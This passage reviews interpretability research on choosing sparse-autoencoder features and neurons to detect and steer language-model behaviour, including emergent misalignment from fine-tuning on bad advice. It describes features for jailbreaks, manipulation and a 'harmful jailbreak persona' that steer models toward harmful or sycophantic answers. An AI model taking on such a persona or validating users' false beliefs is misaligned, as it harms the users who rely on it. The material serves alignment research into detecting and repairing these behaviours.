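Steering 1,000 features takes a lot of compute, so a shorter list needs to be well chosen. For two behaviours, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 features by activation difference with the top 100 by attribution difference. Attribution difference is a gradient-based estimate of how much more a feature contributes to a bad completion than to a good one.

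The first case study examined emergent misalignment in a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They sampled 35 pairs of completions from this model, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt, and used the pairs to compute the attribution difference. They computed the activation difference by comparing the misaligned model with a separate aligned one. They then steered with every feature on both lists, and GPT-5 graded the new answers.

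The attribution list contained more features that could steer towards or away from misalignment, and its features had a larger effect on average. The same was true for the second behaviour, in which a model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The attribution list for this behaviour came from 148 pairs of completions.

The same feature had the highest attribution difference in both cases. It fires on emotionally charged political writing, and steering with it makes the model's answers aggressive and extreme. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. It had the largest effect of any feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are probably percentage points, at least for misalignment, because the aligned model started with no misaligned behaviour. The feature may act mainly as one for an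 extreme style that makes both behaviours more likely.

This comparison clearly favours attribution as a practical method, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the gradient, because the two lists differ in their data as well as their formula. The attribution list comes from one model's good and bad answers to the same prompt, while the activation list comes from two models that may differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour.

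It is hard to use the same data for both scores because Dupre la Tour and Mossing average attribution over the prompt tokens, which both completions in a pair share. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so every feature's activation difference on the prompt is exactly zero, and only the gradient distinguishes the two completions. A fairer test could rank features by their activation differences on the completion tokens. If that list did nearly as well as the attribution list, the paired data would probably explain most of the gain.

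Attribution also has the practical advantage of needing only one model, provided that the model sometimes shows the behaviour and sometimes doesn't. Ranking features by how much fine-tuning changed them requires a closely related model without the behaviour, which may not exist.

### Replications in open-weight models

Researchers outside OpenAI cannot inspect GPT-4o's activations, but they have found similar features in models with public weights. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice. They averaged the residual vectors at the last token before the answer, then subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. Of 131,072 features, they kept the 200 whose decoder directions were most similar to this difference.

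Ten features per model were chosen by hand, using automatic descriptions and a quick steering test with 32 multiple-choice questions. Several features fired on villains, manipulation or jailbreaks, and steering with some of them produced answers about hurting or controlling people. Zero-ablating all ten at a single layer substantially reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. This is weaker evidence about the ranking itself, because the steering test had already helped to choose the features.

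The shortlist was fairly stable when Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. For Llama, 145 features appeared in all three lists of 200, including all ten chosen ones. For Qwen, 158 did, including five of the ten. The chosen features also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, although usually by less. An increase in activation alone therefore does not show that a model has become misaligned, and comparison with a model fine-tuned on good data is an important control.

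Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) included that control in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned four models on good and bad medical, legal and security advice, and ranked features by the activation difference between the two versions. For each domain, they read the descriptions of the 200 features that rose most, picked out those that seemed related to misalignment, and steered the original models with them. They counted a result only if at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

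| Model | Features chosen | Features that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 25% |

Only 25 of the 126 chosen features (about 20%) worked. Vetter and colleagues report that a feature's rank did not correlate with its steering effect. The strongest feature, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, ranked 87th, 120th and 92nd in the three domains. Another Gemma 3 feature, for sarcastic asides, ranked between 24th and 32nd but caused misalignment in only 11% of answers.

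This doesn't necessarily contradict the GPT-4o results, in which rank did help. Most of the features that Vetter and colleagues steered had already reached a top-200 list and been selected by hand. A correlation is much harder to see within such a narrow range than across 1,000 features or a whole SAE.

In a more informative control, Vetter and colleagues compared the chosen features with 50 random ones from the same top-200 lists for three of the models. At their best strengths, the random features produced an average misalignment rate of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones. Promising features were tested at extra strengths, which helped the chosen group somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Most features near the top of the ranking seem to have almost no effect on misalignment by themselves, and reading what a feature responds to was a much better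 guide to its effect than its exact rank.

The replication also supports the idea that causing and repairing misalignment are partly separate. Steering against the strongest misaligning features in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably repair misaligned models. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, steering towards a feature that represents the assistant describing its role reduced misalignment from 23% to 1.7%. This resembles the assistant persona result in GPT-4o.

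### Blocking features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested ranked features in a different way, by preventing fine-tuning from changing them. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they took the 250 features that rose most after fine-tuning on bad financial advice and the 250 that fell most. They steered with each, and kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty. For a feature that had risen, the penalty at each token of the training answers is

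$$\max\left(0,\;f_i^{\text{tuned}}-f_i^{\text{original}}\right)^2,$$

so it applies only when the feature becomes more active than in the original model. Features that had fallen get the same penalty with the sign reversed.

Misalignment on new prompts was 2.8% with a strong penalty on the 20 tested features and 40% without it, but with the penalty, 12% of answers were incoherent. Blocking the 20 features whose activations changed most, without testing them by steering, reduced misalignment only partly. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce it.

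The first comparison is good evidence that steering tests improve on a ranking by activation difference. The random control is weaker than it looks because most random features hardly change during fine-tuning, so the penalty on them would be close to zero whether or not they could affect misalignment. A better control would use features that changed by similar amounts but failed the steering test.

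### Untested features, graders and the range of behaviours

The two GPT-4o studies that steered features by rank covered 2,000 features, less than 0.1% of the SAE, so they can show how often highly ranked features are effective but not what share of all effective features the ranking finds. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the effects of their shortlisted features with the typical effects of random ones, which helps to show that the shortlisted features are unusual. But a random sample is unlikely to include a rare, powerful feature.

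Some evidence suggests that the shortlists miss effective features. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued fine-tuning for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. They repeated their search on the resulting model and found new features at the same layer that could steer misalignment. Blocking these together with the original 20 kept misalignment consistently lower. But the new features may have mattered little in the first misaligned model and become important only when training could no longer use the others.

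All the results also depend on language-model graders, which were used with different rules. Wang and colleagues counted answers that scored 4 or 5 on a five-point scale for evil, and checked samples by hand for each model they called misaligned. Vetter and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and counted answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. They cite a study in which a similar grader agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers, but those answers came from models misled by examples in their prompts, not from steered models.

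Sarcasm is particularly hard to grade. The GPT-4o study's rubric treats obviously satirical answers as incoherent, but counts a harmful answer as harmful even if the model seems to be joking. Since six of the ten strongest features relate to sarcasm, some of the measured misalignment may be sarcastic bad advice. This would still be a real change in behaviour, but not quite the malicious intent the score is meant to capture.

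Wang and colleagues also used the same 44 prompts to select features and to measure their effects, so the reported effects of the selected features are probably somewhat too large. Ustaomeroglu and Qu avoided this problem by evaluating their final models on 29 other prompts. At high penalties, misalignment fell less on these prompts than on the ones used for selection.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, a model could easily grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Misalignment was therefore likely to be among the largest changes in the model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to find even fewer causal features after broader training, in which a model learns many behaviours at once.

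## Steering benchmarks for SAE features, directions and prompts

Each case study so far concerned only one or two behaviours, so its result may depend heavily on them. Steering benchmarks apply the same kind of edit and the same scoring rules to hundreds of concepts. SAE features steered very poorly under the rules of one benchmark, AxBench, in 2025, but features chosen by a discrimination score did much better in 2026.

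### How AxBench scores an edit

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used 500 concepts for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they steered the model while it answered ten ordinary user requests. GPT-4o-mini then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), relating to the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

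$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f},$$

or zero if any of the three ratings is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen used the same rules, and two of their examples show that a steered answer scores well only if it adds the concept and still does what the prompt asked. When they steered Gemma with a feature for China and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended sights in Beijing. The ratings were 2 for concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for instruction, so the answer scored 0, although the ordinary mean is 1. With a feature for alcohol, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

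For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five of the requests, and reported its score on the other five.

### Detection and steering in the 2025 results

The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with descriptions written by language models. Wu and colleagues sampled features from these lists, used each description as a concept, and steered with the feature it described. They therefore didn't choose these features by a discrimination score or by their effect on the output. They note that the descriptions often concern individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

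They also tried choosing features by AUROC. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 answers to unrelated requests. They selected the feature whose highest activation on each text best separated the two sets.

The other methods used the same examples. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely when added to the residual stream. LoRA fine-tunes the model through small additional weight matrices, and LoReFT learns an edit to the model's activations. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept. The table shows averages over the four settings, except for full fine-tuning, which covers only Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts.

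| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
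| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Choosing features by AUROC greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. This is strong evidence against using AUROC alone to find a steering feature for a given concept. The chosen features probably detected more than GPT-4o-mini's writing style. A feature that only detected style would also separate the training texts, but it would probably have scored well below 0.917 on the detection test, which included texts in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense.

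The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference in means but scored less than half as high on steering. This result fits Haufe and colleagues' distinction between filters and patterns, since a probe's weights may include directions that only cancel noise.

ReFT-r1 also steers by adding one direction, so the other methods' low scores do not show that a single direction is too simple an edit. It probably beats the difference in means because it is trained on the model's output, but such training isn't enough by itself. The supervised steering vector was trained only to make the example answers more likely, and it had the lowest steering score of all. This may be partly because Wu and colleagues trained it at one fixed strength and then tested it at others.

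Detection scores were also lower at realistic base rates. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the F1 score of features chosen by description fell from 0.77 on balanced data to 0.28 when about 1% of the texts contained the concept. The F1 score of the difference in means fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

### Interpretability and steering in 90 SAEs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, covering five architectures and six sparsity levels on each of Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered with 100 features from each SAE under AxBench's rules. The average scores were 0.133, 0.171 and 0.142 for the three models, close to AxBench's 0.165. This suggests that the SAEs in AxBench were not unusually bad, though their features may still have been too hard to interpret.

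For the interpretability score, a language model described each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. Ten of the 14 passages were random, so answering "none" every time could score about 71%. Like a discrimination score for a behaviour, this score depends only on when a feature activates, not on what it does.

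Kendall's $\tau$ between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This statistic is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. In roughly 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where $\tau$ was 0.54.

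These figures compare whole SAEs, but someone editing a model usually has one SAE and must choose features from it. Interpretability was a poor guide for choosing them. Using only the most interpretable 10% of features changed the average steering score by −35% for Gemma-2-2B, +10% for Qwen and −19% for Gemma-2-9B.

Wang and colleagues propose selecting features by *Δ token confidence* instead. Like the output score, it requires an edit. They amplify a feature on the prompt "From my experience," and compare the probability of the most likely next token before and after:

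$$\Delta C=\ln\frac{p_{\text{unedited}}}{p_{\text{edited}}} .$$

If the highest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, $\Delta C$ is about −1.39. They look for features with large changes in either direction, since an edit can make the model more or less certain of the next token.

| Model | No selection | Output score | Δ token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
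| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The abstract reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. The table shows improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% relative to the output score.

Even these figures are probably too high. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues formed several sets of features with large changes, some containing only one to five, steered with each set and kept the best. As with Liu and colleagues' alternative feature sets, the best of several will look good partly by chance. The sets chosen by output score were the same size, but Wang and colleagues probably didn't try as many of them.

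After selection, $\tau$ between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08 (interval −0.06 to 0.22). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability cannot predict which SAEs will steer best once the features are well chosen. However, scores based on the best of a few small sets are noisier, which would weaken any correlation.

### Features matched to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results without changing the SAEs' training. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as those on cooking, law and physics, where users tag posts by topic. A feature counts as detecting a tag in a post if it fires on more than a set share of the post's tokens. They tried thresholds from 5% to 95% and scored each feature-tag pair at its best threshold.

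Their score is a calibrated version of F1. Let TPR be the share of posts with the tag that the feature detects, and FPR the share of posts without the tag that it wrongly detects. Their formula is equivalent to

$$F_1^{c}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{1+\mathrm{TPR}+\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

This is the F1 score the feature would have if a share $\pi_0$ of posts had the tag, which makes scores for common and rare tags comparable. Here $\pi_0=0.001$, so the false-positive rate gets a weight of 999.

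Suppose feature X detects 60% of the posts with a tag and 0.1% of the others, while feature Y detects 90% and 1%. Calibrated F1 is 0.46 for X and 0.15 for Y. AUROC computed from the same yes-or-no detections is 0.80 for X and 0.94 for Y, which reverses the ranking. Calibrated F1 favours features that almost never fire anywhere in a post on another topic, even if they miss many relevant posts.

Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags that appeared on fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best remaining pairs. They steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B by clamping each feature at strengths from 100 to 575.

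On several forums, the average was about the same as AxBench's LoRA result for this model, roughly 0.6. SAE features had scored 0.14 to 0.19 in AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but most of its advantage disappeared when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at the concept rating, so the gap comes mainly from fluency and following the request. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

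The output score is the only part of the selection method that involves an edit, and removing it reduced performance only modestly. Even without the output-score filter, the selected features steered better than random features in a comparison that used Neuronpedia's descriptions for both. So in this setting a discrimination score was enough to find features that steer.

However, Jørgensen and Hansen used steering results to tune the score, adjusting $\pi_0$ and the minimum number of posts to improve the concept ratings on seven forums at layer 32. They did not use the other four forums or layer 17 for tuning, so the good results there are more reliable evidence.

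### Why calibrated F1 succeeded where AUROC failed

AxBench used AUROC to select a feature for every concept, whether or not the SAE had a suitable one, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched all combinations of features and tags and kept only the best matches. If one tag in ten has a well-matched feature, their method can keep that tag and drop the other nine, while AxBench averages over all ten. Their result shows that features that match a tag very well often steer the model, but AxBench is closer to the situation of a researcher who already knows which behaviour to change.

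Calibrated F1 may also be a better score for choosing features to steer. It requires a feature to fire on at least 5% of a post's tokens, whereas AxBench used only the highest activation in each text. A feature that fires throughout a discussion of baseball is probably a better candidate for an edit at every token than one that fires on a single word. Ranking features by AUROC and by calibrated F1 on the same texts and tags would show how much the choice of score matters.

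It probably helped too that most of the tags are topics, because a topic has its own vocabulary and a model can add it to almost any answer. Behaviours such as refusing or reasoning step by step are different. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) tested formatting in Gemma-2-9B, using features that were often among the most active at the end of a prompt when it included an instruction, but not when the instruction was left out. The table shows how often the answers had the right format.

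| Edit or prompt | JSON format | All lowercase |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activations | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Best single SAE feature | 43.9% | 92.2% |
| Other SAE features tested | 25.6% and 0% | 91.1% |
| Comparison prompt | 67.1% (the word "JSON" added) | 80.0% (explicit instruction) |

All three JSON features had descriptions related to JSON, but one never produced the format. The two lowercase features had descriptions about audio and punctuation, but both worked well. For these behaviours, neither the ranking nor the description reliably predicted which features would work. The lowercase results may look better than they are, because any lowercase text passes the test, even nonsense. Xie reports that on mathematical reasoning, steering with SAE features worked better than steering with the simpler difference-in-means direction.

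Jørgensen and Hansen found their results particularly sensitive to the minimum number of posts a tag needed to be included. Ordinary F1 worked poorly at first but seemed to do well later, which they attribute to raising this minimum from 20 to 50. More posts make the scores less noisy. Popular topics are also more likely to have their own features, because reconstructing common patterns reduces an SAE's training loss more. Both explanations suggest that the method would work less well for a rare behaviour.

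Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one value for all features, and also point to their own separate choice for each feature as a difference. Wu and colleagues based each choice on five answers, compared with 15 in Jørgensen and Hansen's cross-validation. If a feature works on one request in seven at its best strength, all five answers will score zero 46% of the time, while all 15 will score zero 10% of the time.

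Better tuning could explain some of the improvement, but probably not much. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia descriptions, and the results were largely consistent with AxBench's low scores.

Clamping doesn't seem to be the reason either. In AxBench, it scored 0.088, compared with 0.165 for adding the decoder direction. This is odd because the two edits are identical whenever a feature is inactive. Wu and colleagues' printed formula for clamping leaves out the SAE's activation function. If their code did the same, an inactive feature would have counted as negative, making the edit stronger than intended. This would also explain why they found similar effects from small and large clamping values.

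Tags such as "baseball" are easier to understand than many automatic descriptions, and prompting also scored higher with the tags than in AxBench. LoRA would probably have done better with the tags too, but its result comes from AxBench's original concepts, so the comparison is too favourable to SAE features.

The selected features beat random ones when both sets had Neuronpedia's descriptions, so easier labels cannot explain that difference. But the selected features may represent easier concepts or have more accurate descriptions. Prompting the model with both sets of descriptions would show how much of the difference comes from the concepts themselves.

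Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably made the new results look worse than they were. Steered with a feature labelled "training", Gemma drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge rated the concept 0. The judge also gave 0 to an answer that turned a chicken into a horse when the model was steered with a "cavalry" feature. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the judge, and there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method.

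However, Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well using another public collection of SAEs. The cause could be the SAEs, the model or the steering strengths, and their experiment does not separate these.

### SAE features as inputs to probes

Even if some SAE features steer well, the dictionary may represent many concepts less well than the residual stream does. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this for detection with 113 yes-or-no datasets, mostly on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They fitted linear probes to 16 or 128 features selected by activation difference, and compared these probes with five methods that used the residual vector directly.

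To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they selected the best method for each dataset on validation data and then measured its AUROC on test data. With plenty of balanced data, a probe on SAE features scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes among the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC. Including them didn't help on average with little data or unbalanced classes either. With mislabelled examples, and on most datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes did no better than a simple probe on the residual vector, and often did worse.

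One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Another feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mainly fired on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop.

Single features were occasionally more useful. A feature for ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar dataset, partly because some of the dataset's labels were wrong. On sentences where at least two of three language models disagreed with the original label, the feature was much more accurate than a probe trained on the original labels. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find such errors with an ordinary probe.

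The choice of baseline made a large difference. Probes on SAE features beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest activation over the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens.

These results concern detection, and a poor probe's direction can still steer well. But they weaken one argument for using SAE features as units, which is that the dictionary separates concepts more cleanly than the original activations do. For a concept with labelled examples, the difference in means takes less compute, and in AxBench it was better than the average SAE feature at both detection and steering.

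### Dictionary, choice of feature and strength

A steering score can be low because the dictionary lacks a suitable feature, the researcher chose the wrong one, or the edit had the wrong strength. Strength is probably the least important of these causes in the AxBench results, because random features also scored poorly in Jørgensen and Hansen's experiment.

Steering scores depend heavily on which feature is chosen. Arad and colleagues nearly doubled the average score at one layer by keeping only features with a high output score, and Jørgensen and Hansen reached about 0.6 with features from a public collection. Existing dictionaries therefore contain many features that steer well, and the best ones can do much better than AxBench's average of 0.165. That average is a reasonable estimate for a feature chosen by its automatic description alone.

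But neither improvement shows that an SAE has a good feature for any given concept, since both methods could discard the concepts that didn't work. Wu and colleagues kept every concept, and AUROC selection failed in their test. Either the dictionaries had no good steering feature for most of those concepts, or they had one and AUROC ranked another feature above it. Steering with the top 20 features for each concept, each at its own best strength, would help distinguish these explanations. If one of the 20 usually worked on new requests, the problem would be the ranking. If none did, the problem would more likely be the dictionary, though a good feature could still rank below the top 20.

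## Neurons as units for detection and editing

A better ranking won't help if the dictionary has no good feature for a behaviour. A researcher can instead edit the model's own neurons, which need no extra training, leave no reconstruction error and don't depend on an SAE's random seed. Bricken and colleagues argued against using neurons in 2023 because the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Several groups disputed that in 2026.

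Their evidence concerns three separate claims: that a neuron is readable, meaning that a short description covers the cases in which it is active; that a behaviour depends on few enough neurons to edit; and that editing those neurons changes the behaviour. The first can be true without the other two, since a readable neuron may have no effect on the output, and a behaviour may depend on more readable neurons than anyone can edit.

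### Selective neurons and important neurons

Discrimination scores for neurons are older than SAEs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested one on image classifiers. Let $\mu_{\max}$ be a unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its mean on all the other classes. Its class selectivity is

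$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

which is 0 for a unit that is equally active on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one. They ablated units one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. Selective units were no more important than unselective ones, and in some layers they were slightly less important.

The result depends on the measure of importance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that removing a selective unit could badly damage accuracy on particular classes while barely changing the average. A network that lost all accuracy on one of 1,000 classes would lose only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. Someone who wants to change one behaviour should therefore measure that behaviour, and by that standard selectivity is more informative than Morcos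 and colleagues' result suggests.

In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos changed selectivity directly by adding a term to the training loss. They could make a network much less selective without reducing its accuracy, so a network can do the task without very selective units. A normally trained network may still use the ones it has.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2022) examined methods for ranking neurons. They treated the coordinates of word vectors in two multilingual models as units and looked for grammatical attributes such as number and tense. Researchers had usually ranked such units with a probe, then tested the ranking by how well the same probe did with only the top units. That test confuses the quality of the ranking with that of the probe, because a good probe can do well with mediocre units.

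It also measures only what the units encode. Antverg and Belinkov therefore edited the top-ranked units and checked whether the model predicted the same word with a different attribute, such as the plural instead of the singular. The best units for reading an attribute were not always the best for changing it. The model tended to use the units ranked highest by difference in mean activation more than those ranked highest by the two probe-based methods. AxBench later found that steering directions computed from the difference in means also outperformed those from a linear probe.

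### Two meanings of "neuron"

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), includes a test of whether a method can find the units that hold a particular intermediate variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The researcher patches in those units' values from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as it should if only that variable had changed. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions by training on such patches and so had an advantage, because its training closely resembled the test. That advantage does not explain why SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates of the hidden vector, which the paper calls neurons.

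The coordinates in both studies differ from MLP neurons, whose activations come before the MLP's second matrix. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neuron activations would change what the layer computes. The MLP's output has no such natural axes, because one could rotate the residual stream, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single active neuron typically affects all 4,096 coordinates of its layer's MLP output.

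Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this matters. They studied subject-verb agreement, where Llama 3.1 8B should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is", and looked for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for a behaviour. For each of four sentence types, they ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked units, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the modified model on 40 new pairs.

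The score $m$ is the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. If $m(M)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ the score with only circuit $C$ intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every unit ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Completeness is the same fraction, measured after ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning it is enough to produce the behaviour and nothing else can replace it. The completeness test detects substitutes that ablating one unit at a time would miss.

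With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, a different attribution method, the neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits. RelP treats the attention weights, the normalisation factor and part of the MLP's nonlinearity as constants during the backward pass, and needs one backward pass where integrated gradients needs ten. With RelP, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness.

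The SAE comparison is reasonably fair. Arora and colleagues let the SAE circuits include error terms as single units, which probably helped the SAEs because one error term can contain a lot of information. However, they used public SAEs, and better-trained ones might need fewer features. The result also held when they chose the units using only the original sentences, without the paired alternatives.

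However, the 200 neurons only have to account for the choice between singular and plural, because setting the other neurons to their averages preserves whatever the test sentences have in common. The experiment also selected the neurons by attribution, so it shows that small causal sets of neurons exist, but not that an activation difference would have found them.

### Steering the steps from Dallas to Austin

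Arora and colleagues also steered neurons involved in a short chain of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first infer that the state is Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. They used attribution to identify 257 neurons for this question in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. They then picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin".

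They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, mostly in the way their descriptions suggested. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The exception was the group for the general concept of a state. They chose the neurons and the multiplier for each group by hand, so the results show that some readable neurons are causal, but not what fraction of them are.

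The more systematic test multiplied the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group by values from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions. In most examples, this was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Because the edit at most doubled the neuron's usual activation, it is better evidence of what the neuron does in ordinary use than most steering experiments provide.

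### What a neuron writes

Neurons are usually described by the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also examines their output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the residual stream. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the Gospel is John's. An automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

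To read a neuron's output, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that shows how small changes in one vector affect another. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Unlike the logit lens, it therefore accounts for what later layers usually do with a vector. But some positions contribute noisy gradients, and any average can miss an effect that occurs only in particular contexts.

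Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add "John" in one text and something unrelated in another. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

Facts were more spread out, and making the model get one wrong usually took changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Editing one or two neurons may therefore not be enough, even when they are interpretable.

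Neurons also cause a problem for discrimination scores that SAE features don't. In most current models, the activation of neuron $j$ is a product,

$$a_j=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are two learned vectors. If $g_j\cdot x$ is very negative, the first factor is close to zero and the gate is closed. If the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation positive or negative. The "John" neuron has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. Adding that vector to the residual stream would do the opposite.

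Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on half of the prompts with a behaviour, −4 on the other half, and 0 on all prompts without it. Its activation difference is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5, so it looks useless. If we score positive and negative activations separately, each side has an activation difference of magnitude 2 and an AUROC of 0.75. A ranking of neurons should therefore treat the two sides, or *poles*, as separate units.

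### Choosing neurons without labelled examples

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used this combination of inputs and outputs to choose neurons for practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readouts. Neither method needed labelled examples.

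These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods. The reverse happened in AxBench, where SAE features chosen by AUROC were good detectors but steered badly. A better detector is therefore not reliably a better steering vector when the units being compared were chosen in different ways.

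The good steering results may come more from the J-lens than from using neurons. SAE features also steered better on AxBench when Arad and colleagues selected them by their effect on the output. A fair comparison would require using the same readout to choose the neurons and SAE features, and steering both with edits of the same size.

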